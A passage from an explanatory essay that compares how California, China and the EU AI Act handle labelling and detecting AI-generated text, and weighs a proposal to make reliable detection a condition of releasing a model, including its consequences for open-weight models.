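California's law doesn't help the editor with the letter against the bus lanes. In China, the sender could delete the visible label before posting the letter, and pasting the text wouldn't carry over the metadata. If the sender had asked for an unlabelled version, the provider's records could help the authorities find the account, but the measures don't give a newspaper the right to search them. China's rules therefore come closest to supporting the account claim, but they considerably reduce privacy.

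California's law already requires detection tools to show information about the system and withhold information about the person, a separation WITNESS wanted the EU to make. Companies that license their systems must also require customers to preserve the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled it. That could work for a contract with a software company, but revoking a licence does little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

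### Should detection be a condition of release?

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in *Generative AI Models Should Include Detection Mechanisms as a Condition for Public Release* (2023). An organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a model's output before releasing the model to the public. It would also have to offer a public tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a given item. Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's rules for providers.

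The AI Act adopts part of this idea. Providers must make output detectable, and the Code requires them to test their methods before putting a system on the market. But the Act applies to systems rather than models, and it accepts technical limits. The Code also allows a text detector that most people can't use, whereas the proposal would give the accused resident the same test as the editor.

For hosted models, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as reliable. A regulator that demanded 99% detection of 200-token letters at a 1% false positive rate would have blocked ChatGPT on OpenAI's published figures. One that accepted 80% would have allowed it, but a fifth of unedited letters would have gone undetected. Providers could improve detection by keeping logs, which the Code makes optional, so a strict release condition might push companies to store far more of their users' conversations.

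Requiring a detector as a condition of release would also favour large companies, which can afford detectors and the staff to run them. Shared detectors would reduce that advantage. Such a rule would suit Srinivasan's modest goal of making evasion harder so that people can identify most text from popular models, without relying on watermarks in high-stakes cases.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If the condition required a mark that survives further training, it would amount to a ban on publishing model weights, because current structural marks don't survive such training. If an easily removable mark were enough, developers could publish, but the rule would catch only users who left the mark in place. A ban would do serious harm to researchers and to companies that need to run models on their own computers. It also wouldn't remove the models already in circulation, so the resident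 could still use one to write the letter.
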